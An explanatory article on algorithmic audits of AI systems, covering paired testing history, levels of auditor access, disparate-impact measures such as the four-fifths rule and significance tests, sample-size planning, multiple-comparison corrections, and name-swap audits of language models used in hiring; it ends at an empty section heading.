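# Algorithmic Audits of AI Systems: External Audits, Impersonation Testing and the Limits of Black-Box Access

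## What an algorithmic audit is and what the auditor can see

An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of an automated system that tests whether it works as intended and whether it treats groups of people differently. Auditors have examined software that screens job applicants, ranks search results, selects advertisements, recommends videos and scores criminal defendants for risk, and more recently they have examined chatbots. *Auditing AI* (Aidinoff, Armstrong and colleagues, MIT Press, 2026) defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the main claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) begins its overview of the field from that definition.

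An auditor under this definition needs a standard to measure the system against. For example, a hiring tool might read résumés and score each applicant from 0 to 100, with the employer interviewing everyone who scores 70 or more. The company that built the tool, the provider, claims that the score reflects only skills and experience. Applicants expect equal records to earn equal scores. A regulator may limit how far the results for men and women can differ. The auditor chooses one or more of these standards and measures how far the tool departs from them.

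The provider's own staff also test the tool. In a product test, engineers check that the software opens every file format and returns a score within two seconds. In an internal evaluation, staff might score ten thousand old applications before release and compare the results for women and men, as an auditor would. An audit differs from these in who does the work and for what purpose. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. They accept an in-house team as auditors if it is separate from the engineers who built the system, but exclude studies of prototypes that researchers trained themselves, because these have no real product as their target. Diakopoulos suggests "evaluation" or "assurance" for a product team's checks on its own work. The US National Telecommunications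 and Information Administration's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) likewise acknowledges that companies can audit themselves but reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations.

An external audit is carried out by people who do not work for the organisation that built or runs the system. Birhane and colleagues use a narrower definition. They class an outside firm hired by the provider as an internal auditor, because a contract, and usually a fee, ties it to the company it audits.

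Algorithmic audits are only partly comparable to financial audits. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Auditing AI*, notes that a company under financial audit must hand over its records, whereas most AI auditors work from the outside without the provider's cooperation. *Auditing Algorithms* (2021), an earlier overview by Metaxa, Park and colleagues, included this outside position in its definition of an audit, in which the auditor queries an algorithm repeatedly and draws conclusions from its outputs. The definition in *Auditing AI* (2026) is broader and covers auditors who read the provider's files as well as those who can only send queries.

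Metaxa's group recently studied chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, from the outside. The researchers compiled the abortion laws of the 50 US states, collected thousands of chatbot answers to questions real people might ask, and checked them against the laws. Average accuracy was around 78%, ranging from 44% for North Dakota, which restricts abortion heavily, to 99% for Vermont.

### From paired testers to software

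The method is older than the systems researchers now apply it to. In 1953 and 1954 the Committee on Civil Rights in East Manhattan sent a Black tester to a real estate broker to ask for a certain type of apartment, then sent a white tester to the same office with an identical request. The testers met discrimination at 22 of the 27 firms they visited. In *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, Oh and Yinger (2015) searched for the origin of housing audits and found no earlier published case. Civil rights groups used such tests during the 1960s to enforce new fair-housing laws. In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development began the first national study, which Wienk, Reid and colleagues (1979) reported in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets*.

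In a paired test of this kind, two testers are assigned similar incomes and household details. They contact the same agent separately, usually in random order, and independently record what the agent told and showed them. If one group fares worse across many pairs, the difference points to chance or discrimination. In the 2012 national study, the share of tests in which the white homebuyer saw more houses was 9 percentage points higher than the share in which the Black homebuyer saw more. Oh and Yinger concede that researchers cannot randomly assign race to a person, so some other difference between the two testers may influence the agent.

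Correspondence tests get around this by replacing the person with a document. Researchers write equivalent applications and randomly assign each a name that signals race or sex. In a well-known example, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021, *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*). Others have since varied age, disability, criminal record, religion and sexual orientation in the same way (Gaddis, 2018, *Audit Studies*). Researchers gain control with this method, but they usually see only the employer's first reply. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of over 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in hiring, of which just 13 followed the process as far as a job offer.

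Software came under similar scrutiny early on. American Airlines launched SABRE, a computer reservation system, in 1960. Travel agents later came to use it, and in time its displays favoured the airline's own flights. Rival airlines compiled data on the search results, and Metaxa counts this work among the earliest known audits of an AI system. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. The president of American Airlines, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was the reason the airline had built the system. In 1984 the board ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

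Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, began from the SABRE case and proposed to adapt the audit study to internet platforms. They expected one large change. A study of landlords estimates how common discrimination is across a market, and no single landlord matters much to the result. An audit of a search engine concerns one powerful company, which has both a motive and the means to resist. They set out five designs:

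- In a code audit, researchers obtain the program and examine it directly.
- In a user survey, which they call a noninvasive user audit, ordinary users describe or share what the platform showed them.
- In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated queries to the platform and stores the results, without behaving like a user.
- In an audit with synthetic users, also called sock puppets, the researchers' software runs accounts that behave like people with chosen characteristics.
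- In a crowdsourced audit, researchers pay or recruit real people to act as the testers.

Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourcing was the most promising method, largely because US computer-crime law and the platforms' terms of service put researchers who used scripts or false accounts at risk. They had little hope for code audits because companies guard their code and even expert programmers disagree about what a published ranking algorithm does. Seven years later, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 audits of public-facing systems in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, 21 of them on discrimination. He found that code auditing was still under-explored, although a growing number of influential algorithms were open to inspection.

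### Levels of access

The five designs give the researcher very different kinds of access to a system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies this access on a scale from software security (black, grey and white boxes) and adds its own category for information outside the model. The résumé tool can illustrate each category.

With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and observes outputs but sees nothing else. An auditor of the résumé tool submits applications and reads the scores. The auditor can discover that the same résumé scores 74 under one name and 68 under another, or that applicants from one district rarely reach 70, but not which part of the system is responsible. The gap might arise in the model that scores the text or in a filter that discards some applications before they reach the model, and the auditor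 cannot tell these apart from outside. A user survey reveals even less, because the researcher does not control the inputs.

Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as embeddings (the lists of numbers into which a model converts text) and the probabilities from which it produces an output. If the résumé tool computes a probability that the applicant suits the job and then rounds it to a whole-number score, an auditor who sees the probability can detect differences that the rounding hides.

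White-box access lets the auditor inspect and run the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a particular input). The auditor can also compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in an input or a weight, and can fine-tune the model (train it further). In the résumé tool, an auditor could look for activations that correlate with the applicant's sex even when the résumé does not state it, suppress them, and see whether the score changes. Casper and colleagues describe a variant, de facto white-box access, in which the auditor may run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights.

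Outside-the-box access covers information about development and use, such as training data, code, documents and the results of internal tests. For the résumé tool, these might show that the model was trained on ten years of one employer's hiring decisions, that staff had found a gap between men and women before release, or that most customers set the cut-off at 85 instead of 70. Such settings can determine what an audit finds. Vecchione and colleagues describe a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers should have set the confidence threshold at 99%, the level it recommended for public safety uses. The testers replied that they had used 80% because it was the product's default.

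An auditor can have outside-the-box access without white-box access, and vice versa. They may have every document but no means of running the model, or have the weights but know nothing about the data behind them. Writers also define these labels differently. Diakopoulos counts source code and training procedures as white-box material, while Casper and colleagues class both as outside-the-box, so Sandvig's code audit would count as outside-the-box under their scheme. When Casper and colleagues wrote, voluntary external audits of leading AI models usually relied on black-box access, and whether such access is sufficient is disputed.

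### Unequal treatment and unequal results

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that the law restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. A system that doesn't receive a protected attribute as an input can still respond to it through a proxy, which is another input that carries information about the attribute. A postcode can indicate race, a graduation year reveals age, and a place on a women's football team reveals sex.

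US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. The résumé tool would do this if it deducted points because the applicant's name was a woman's. Disparate impact means that a rule that is neutral on its face produces unequal results. Suppose the tool deducts points for any break in employment longer than six months. The rule applies to everyone, but if more women than men have taken such breaks to raise children, fewer women will reach 70. Of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who apply, 300 men and 220 women might pass. Their selection rates, the shares of each group that receive the favourable decision, would then be 30% and 22%. Yet if an auditor swapped a man's name for a woman's on any of these résumés, the score would not change. The law does not forbid every such result, and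 an employer may defend a rule by showing that the job requires it.

Proxies blur the distinction. A rule about postcodes may be a crude measure of commuting time or a deliberate substitute for race, and the scores would be the same either way. Reading the code usually doesn't settle the matter. Sandvig and colleagues remark that no disclosed algorithm will contain a line that checks an applicant's race and then discriminates, and that the harm may come from an algorithm in combination with its data. The older tests in housing and employment measured treatment, whereas many algorithmic audits compare a system's accuracy across groups. Vecchione and colleagues point out that these are different problems, although people often call both bias.

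### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor of the résumé tool might ask whether there is a disparity between men and women, whether the score depends on the applicant's sex, or why the tool scores people as it does. Vecchione and colleagues distinguish audits by observation, by experiment and by direct inspection, which correspond roughly to these three questions.

The auditor establishes a disparity by comparing outcomes across groups. This requires results for enough people in each group and a reliable way to tell who belongs to which. The results may come from the employer's records of real applicants or from an audit set, the collection of inputs on which the auditor tests the system. The auditor doesn't have to manipulate anything. The study of chatbots and abortion law found its disparity this way, comparing states instead of groups of people.

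To test whether the output depends on a particular attribute, the auditor changes the attribute, or the signal of it, holds the rest of the input fixed and compares the outputs. The auditor must control the inputs, so this test requires at least black-box access. Its result can differ from that of a test for disparity. The tool that penalises career breaks produces a gap between men and women even though its scores do not depend on the name. Another tool might mark down women's names and still pass equal shares of both sexes, if the women who applied had stronger résumés.

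To explain the scores, the auditor needs evidence of which inputs the model relies on, what it learned from its training data, and what choices the provider made. This evidence may come from the model's internals, from its data and documentation, or from further experiments that test one suspected cause at a time. Possible causes of the gap between 30% and 22% include the rule on career breaks, a training set of past decisions that favoured men, and a difference in experience between the men and women who applied.

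## Defining the behaviour to test and the size of the sample

To test the complaint that the résumé tool is biased, an auditor first has to define what to measure. The gap between 30% and 22% in the earlier example depends on who counts as an applicant, the cut-off of 70, and the decision to compare men with women. With a cut-off of 85, the same scores would produce different rates.

### From a complaint to a testable claim

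An auditor first needs to know whose standard applies. The provider of a résumé-screening tool might claim that its scores reflect skills and experience. To test that claim, the auditor could ask two experienced recruiters to rate 500 résumés independently for one job, then check whether at least 90% of the résumés that both consider qualified score 70 or more. Under US employment law, the auditor would instead compare the selection rates of different groups. A tool could pass the first test and still select men far more often than women.

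The population tested has to match the claim, so résumés from recent graduates are a poor audit set for a tool that screens warehouse staff. Even the definition of an applicant can change the result. Under *Questions & Answers*, guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a person who withdraws voluntarily no longer counts as an applicant. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 women withdrew before the tool scored them, while no men did. The women's selection rate would rise from 22% to 27.5%, and most of the gap with men would disappear. The auditor would then want to know why so many women withdrew.

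The auditor also has to choose which decision to measure, which could be the score, the invitation to interview or the job offer. The four-fifths rule, explained below, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) adopted with three other federal agencies. Under the guidelines, the agencies start with the whole selection process for a job. If it shows no adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group, they usually do not examine its parts. An audit of the résumé tool covers only one part, and the interviews that follow may widen or close any gap in selection rates.

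Complaints about social media also need to be turned into testable claims. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) recommends that auditors choose an outcome to measure, such as the number of harmful videos recommended, and a treatment, which is the input they will vary, such as the time a user spends on a video. Auditors should also control for confounders, which are factors that affect both the attribute being compared and the outcome. A user's interests, for example, may influence both viewing time and recommendations. Auditors also need a baseline to separate the effect of the treatment from the feed's random variation. The complaint that a feed pushes harmful videos at teenagers might become this claim: "New accounts registered to 15-year-olds that finish every dieting video receive at least twice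 the share of harmful videos in their first 500 recommendations as otherwise identical accounts that skip those videos."

### Rates, ratios and gaps

Three simple measures cover most comparisons of decisions between groups. If group 1 is the group with the highest selection rate and group 2 is the group of interest, then:

- selection rate: s = number of people selected from the group ÷ number of applicants from the group
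- impact ratio: s₂ ÷ s₁
- demographic parity gap: s₁ − s₂

In the résumé example, the impact ratio is 0.22 ÷ 0.30, or 0.73, and the demographic parity gap is 8 percentage points.

The ratio and the gap can give different impressions of the size of a disparity. Rates of 50% and 40% have the same impact ratio, 0.8, as rates of 10% and 8%, but the gaps are 10 percentage points and 2 percentage points. The ratio also changes if the auditor counts rejections instead of selections. The EEOC gives the example of a rule against hiring anyone with an arrest record, which might disqualify 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The ratio of the selection rates, 90% and 96%, is a reassuring 0.94, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

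None of these measures depends on whether the people selected were suitable. An auditor who has a reliable record of who was suitable can compare the groups' true positive rates, the shares of suitable people whom the system selects. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, lists the difference between these rates alongside the selection measures, and points out that none of these group measures identifies which individual decisions were unfair. For example, a rejected woman cannot tell from an impact ratio of 0.73 whether she would have scored higher had she been a man.

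### The four-fifths rule and the significance test

Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The résumé tool's ratio of 0.73 is below that threshold. The EEOC calls this a rule of thumb that directs the agencies' attention to serious discrepancies and is "not intended as a legal definition".

The ratio does not reflect how many people it is based on. In another of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The rates are 20% and 15%, a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black selection rate would have been higher. The agencies would not infer adverse impact from these numbers alone, though they might if the lower rate persisted over time.

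Auditors therefore add a significance test, which measures how easily chance could produce the gap. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use the common two-sample z-test. For groups of n₁ and n₂ applicants, the auditor first calculates the selection rate of everyone together, p, and then divides the gap by its standard error (the typical size of a chance gap):

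- p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)
- z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

If the true rates were equal, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 in about 5% of samples. Bommasani and colleagues count a result as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the résumé tool's z is about 4.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 of each and the same rates, z is 1.3, which is below the threshold.

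In very large samples, a significance test can detect a gap too small to matter. The difference between selection rates of 50% and 49% becomes significant with about 20,000 people in each group, although the impact ratio is 0.98. In small samples, the test often misses large gaps that are real, which is why the EEOC made the four-fifths rule its main measure. Under the guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 can still indicate adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, as the agencies judged it to be in the arrest-record example. A ratio below 0.8 may not indicate adverse impact if the numbers are small, or if a special recruiting programme has made one group's applicants unusual.

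### Why the numbers do not settle a legal case

An employer can fail both tests and still win in court. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination:

1. The person suing must show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity.
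2. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The ratio and the z-test cover only part of the first step. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that nonwhite staff held most of the cannery jobs and few of the others. The Supreme Court ruled that such figures were not enough and that the workers had to identify the specific practices responsible. For the résumé tool, this might mean isolating the deduction for career breaks. Passing both tests does not clear an employer either. The EEOC warns that unlawful discrimination may exist whatever the difference in selection rates, for example when a manager rejects one applicant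 because of her sex.

The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines are unconstitutional, because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent and so push employers towards decisions based on race. It would require an employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Title VII's disparate-impact provisions would remain, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce them. An auditor can still use 0.8 as a threshold, but the audit report should explain why and not present it as the line between legal and illegal.

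### One job or all jobs

The choice of unit can reverse a finding. Suppose an employer uses the same tool to screen applicants for driving jobs and clerical jobs. Each job has 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 50 of 100 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.83 for group A |
| Clerk | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 for group B |
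| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.90 for group B |

With the jobs combined, the impact ratio is 0.9 and z is 1.0, so the tool passes both tests. For the clerical job alone, the ratio is 0.6 and z is 2.9, so the tool fails both. In the combined figures, Group B's advantage among drivers masks its disadvantage among clerks.

Pooling jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose the tool selects half the applicants for one job and a fifth for a more competitive one, regardless of group. If 160 members of group A apply for the first job and 40 for the second, and group B does the reverse, the overall selection rates are 44% for group A and 26% for group B. The ratio of these rates is 0.59 because more of group B applied for the competitive job, even though the tool treated both groups alike within each job.

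The EEOC's guidance analyses each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors should do the same when one vendor screens applicants for many employers, although the official example for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools, appears to pool the employers' data. They compare this to pooling across jobs, where a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still have equal overall selection rates. However, a pooled figure may be right for a claim about a whole labour market or platform.

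### How many people the test needs

An audit split by job has fewer people in each comparison, so the auditor should calculate the necessary sample before collecting data. The calculation depends on two error rates. The significance level, usually 5%, is the risk of finding a difference when none exists. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it does exist. For two equal groups with expected selection rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

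n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The square of their sum is 7.84. For rates of 50% and 40%, the terms in square brackets add up to 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, and the squared gap is 0.01. The result is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384 people per group.

For rates of 10% and 8%, the bracket falls to 0.1636, but the squared gap falls much more, to 0.0004. The auditor needs about 3,200 people per group, more than eight times as many, to detect a disparity with the same impact ratio. Employers that reject nearly everyone are therefore hard to audit from their own records.

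If the true rates are 50% and 40% but the auditor tests only 100 people per group, the test has a power of about 30%, so it will miss the difference in about seven audits out of ten. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment. The auditor should also report a confidence interval, the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data. For the résumé tool with 100 men and 100 women, the 95% interval runs from about 4 points in favour of women to 20 points in favour of men. With 1,000 of each, it runs from about 4 to 12 points in favour of men.

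The formula gives only the sample size needed to detect a difference. If the true impact ratio is exactly 0.8, the measured ratio will fall below 0.8 in only about half of all samples, even with 384 people per group. An auditor who needs to show that the ratio is below 0.8 must plan for a larger sample or a more severe disparity.

When group sizes differ, the size of the smaller group limits how small a difference the audit can detect. To detect a difference between a rate of 50% in a large group and 40% in a small one, the auditor needs at least 188 people in the small group, however many the large group contains. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. With 30 people in each group and a selection rate of 50% in one, the rate in the other would have to fall to about 18% for the test to reach 80% power.

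Repeated measurements of the same person or account add less information than measurements of new ones. Suppose an auditor runs 20 accounts on a video platform and records 500 recommendations for each. The 10,000 recommendations are not independent, because each account's early behaviour influences what it sees later. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of observations per account and r is the correlation between observations from the same account. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces the 10,000 recommendations to the equivalent of about 385 independent ones. Adding accounts would therefore help this auditor far more than running longer sessions. Paired tests require a different calculation, because the two inputs in each pair are deliberately alike.

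### False positives from many comparisons

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% risk of a false positive. If an auditor tests 20 jobs in which the groups' true selection rates are equal, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing several protected attributes, cut-offs and metrics for each job soon raises the number of comparisons into the hundreds.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. For 10 jobs, each result would have to reach the 0.5% level. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it also misses many real disparities. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that the auditor reports as significant.

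The correction uses p-values, each of which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and reports that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

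Suppose 10 jobs yield p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.018, 0.019, 0.032 and 0.045, and four more above 0.05. The first six limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030. The largest p-value within its limit is 0.019, so the auditor reports that job and the three with smaller p-values. These include the job with a p-value of 0.018, even though its limit is 0.015. The auditor would have reported six jobs without any correction and only one with the Bonferroni correction.

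In the hiring records that Bommasani and colleagues studied, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons reduced the share of positions showing adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. They add that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, because the EEOC can choose to investigate particular employers. The correction suits an auditor who searches many jobs for problems, but an auditor who examines a single job because of a complaint makes only one comparison.

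### Why the plan comes first

These corrections work only if the auditor counts every comparison, including those left out of the report. An auditor who sees no gap at a cut-off of 70 might try 85, then women over 40, then the demographic parity gap in place of the ratio, and publish whichever result is significant. Each step may seem reasonable on its own, but the reported p-value no longer reflects the risk of a false positive. A provider that tests its own product can use the same freedom to search for a favourable result.

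Letting the results determine when to stop collecting data causes a similar problem. If an auditor checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as z reaches 1.96, the risk of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. The auditor can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance or using a stricter threshold at each check.

A written plan should specify the standard, population, decision, groups, unit, metric, threshold, sample size, correction for multiple comparisons and rules for excluding data. It should also give reasons for any settings that the provider may later contest. In the dispute over Amazon's face recognition product, testing at both the default confidence threshold and the one Amazon recommended would have shown how much of the result depended on that choice.

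The auditor can file a dated copy of the plan with a third party so that readers can compare the plan with the report. Unplanned findings can still be valuable, and the auditor should report them as exploratory. If an unexpected gap appears among applicants over 60, the auditor can write that comparison into a new plan and test it on applicants who were not in the original sample.

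## Changing one attribute and comparing the outputs

In a paired test, the auditor submits the same résumé under both a woman's and a man's name and compares the scores. This can show whether the résumé tool would have scored a rejected woman differently under a man's name, which an impact ratio cannot show.

### Building the pairs

The auditor starts with base cases, the résumés that will appear in every version. Real résumés resemble those the tool will process in use, but they contain details that can contradict a new name. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, obtained applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district through a public records request. Before changing the names, they had to remove mentions of husbands, wives and ethnic background, and replace the applicants' colleges. Synthetic résumés don't need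 these edits but are less realistic. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, built 1,073 synthetic résumés from the US Department of Labor's standard descriptions of the tasks in each occupation.

Base cases should also vary in quality. If the cut-off is 70 and the tool gives a résumé 95 under one name and 80 under another, both versions pass and the decision doesn't show the difference. Barach similarly points out that a small shift in score changes individual decisions only for applicants near the threshold. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave each of their 100 base résumés a minor weakness, such as a missing secondary skill, so that scores could rise as well as fall.

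Next the auditor chooses a signal of the attribute, such as a name, a pronoun, a photograph or membership of a club. The system has to recognise the signal. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models they tested to state the race and sex of each synthetic applicant, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched the intended group. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that models recognised its Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time but its white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because the models answered that they could not tell. A gap between the Black and white versions in that study may therefore partly reflect the models identifying one group's race and usually not the other's.

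The auditor then assigns names to résumés at random, randomises the order of submission, and sends each version in a separate session so that the model never receives both together. Some tools compare applicants side by side, and a model may favour whichever résumé comes first. To correct for this, Tan and colleagues ran every comparison twice with the positions swapped and averaged the results.

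Finally, the auditor repeats some identical submissions, because a language model can return different answers to the same request. If the score of an unchanged résumé typically moves by four points between submissions, a four-point difference between the man's and the woman's version of one résumé means little. Nghiem and colleagues sent every version twice. They used the setting that makes a model always choose its most probable next word, but the computing systems that run these models still introduce small variations.

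### Analysing the results within pairs

Suppose an auditor submits each of 1,000 résumés to the tool twice, once with a man's name (version A) and once with a woman's (version B), and gets these results.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 450 | 60 |
| A fails | 40 | 450 |

The tool treats 900 pairs alike. It passes only A in 60 pairs and only B in 40, so the selection rates are 51% and 49%. McNemar's test uses only the 100 pairs that disagree. If the name made no difference, each of these would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin. With b pairs favouring A and c favouring B:

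McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (60 − 40)² ÷ 100 = 4.0

The p-value is about 0.046, just below the 5% threshold. The two-sample z-test, which ignores the pairing, gives z = 0.9 and a p-value of 0.37 for the same 2-point gap. It treats the 2,000 submissions as unrelated, so the large differences in quality between résumés, which cancel within a pair, count as noise. Pairing helps less when a tool rejects almost everyone. If all 900 agreeing pairs were rejections, the rates would be 6% and 4%, and the unpaired test would also be significant, with z = 2.05.

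A result this close to the significance threshold depends on the formula. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) use a common variant that subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it. For the 1,000 résumés, this gives a test statistic of 3.61 and a p-value of 0.057. The auditor should specify the formula in the written plan and report the confidence interval, which here runs from almost zero to about 4 points in favour of men.

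An auditor who can see the scores should use them, because the average difference within pairs, divided by its standard error, can reveal an effect of two or three points that rarely moves anyone across the cut-off. Pairs made from the same résumé or job advertisement are not independent. Gao and colleagues created four pairs for each job posting and calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole postings instead of single pairs.

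### What audits of language models have found

In one of the earlier large tests of this kind, Gaebler and colleagues took 801 real applications, made eight versions of each (four races and two sexes), and asked eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, to rate each applicant from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. On GPT-3.5, the one model they tested further, the pattern held when they reworded the prompt, told the model to follow the EEOC's guidelines, or replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

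Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, each on 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. Each prompt gave the employer, title and location from a real job posting and asked for a yes or no answer on whether to offer the applicant a telephone interview. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large US companies. Only the applicant with the white name received a yes in 953 pairs, and only the applicant with the Black name did in 443, which gives a McNemar statistic of about 186.

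Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. On sex, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with complete data favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that providers changed post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. Their test cannot confirm this, and the claim of a reversal depends on a single model from before 2024.

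That model has since been retired. A paired test describes only one version of a model, on the dates of the test. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated an audit of a simulated venture capital fund, in which models decided whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in sex, origin and university. Only one of the four models tested in the first round, in September 2025, was still available under the same name through the same service a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size.

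The bias an audit finds can also depend on which output it measures. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 résumés, and the estimates averaged 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. In a follow-up that isolated the name, title and pronouns, a DeepSeek model acting as an ordinary recruiter gave men 1.47% more. The DeepSeek model in Gao and colleagues' study advanced women more often, by 2.12 points. The two results do not contradict each other, because the prompts and probably the model versions differed, but an auditor who measured only interviews or only pay would have reported bias in only one direction.

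### What a name signals besides race or sex

A paired test changes a signal of race or sex, such as a name, not the person's actual race or sex. The signal usually brings other information with it. The name Dorothy, for example, sounds older than Madison. Keita and colleagues point out that a name also suggests education, income and citizenship. If an auditor compares one Black name common among poorer families with one white name common among richer ones, the tool may be responding to class.

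Using many names reduces the risk that one unusual name drives the result. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each combination of race and sex, and none appeared on more than 12 résumés. Gaebler and colleagues used 20. A larger pool does not help if the names in one group differ systematically from those in the other, so the auditor should also match names on typical birth decade and, where records allow, parents' education. Comparing results for names that signal different classes within the same race directly tests how much class matters.

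Using several signals at once makes a profile more realistic but the results harder to interpret. In Keita and colleagues' main experiment, the male versions also used words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". Their follow-up used 300 résumés and paired some male names with the female wording and vice versa. With the wording fixed, a male name, title and pronoun raised the salary estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, and in one of four that played a senior expert. The male wording raised it in all eight cases. An auditor who had run only the main experiment might have attributed the effect to the name when it came largely from the wording.

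Other signals have the same weakness. Tan and colleagues removed names from résumés for jobs in Singapore and varied the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The 18 models they tested tended to favour the details associated with Chinese and white men. Languages were the strongest signal of ethnicity. When they were removed, one model's accuracy at identifying ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13, where 1 is perfect. The researchers excluded jobs that required a particular language, but an employer in Singapore might still reasonably value Mandarin, so part of the preference may be for a language skill rather than an ethnicity.

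Passing a name test does not show that a tool ignores race and sex. A tool that deletes names before scoring will pass, but it may still respond to proxies for them. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the impact ratios barely changed, and the models could still infer race and sex accurately. In the hiring records that Bommasani and colleagues studied, the scores were based on how applicants played online games, so there were no names to swap, but some positions still showed racial disparities.

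### Test prompts and deployed prompts

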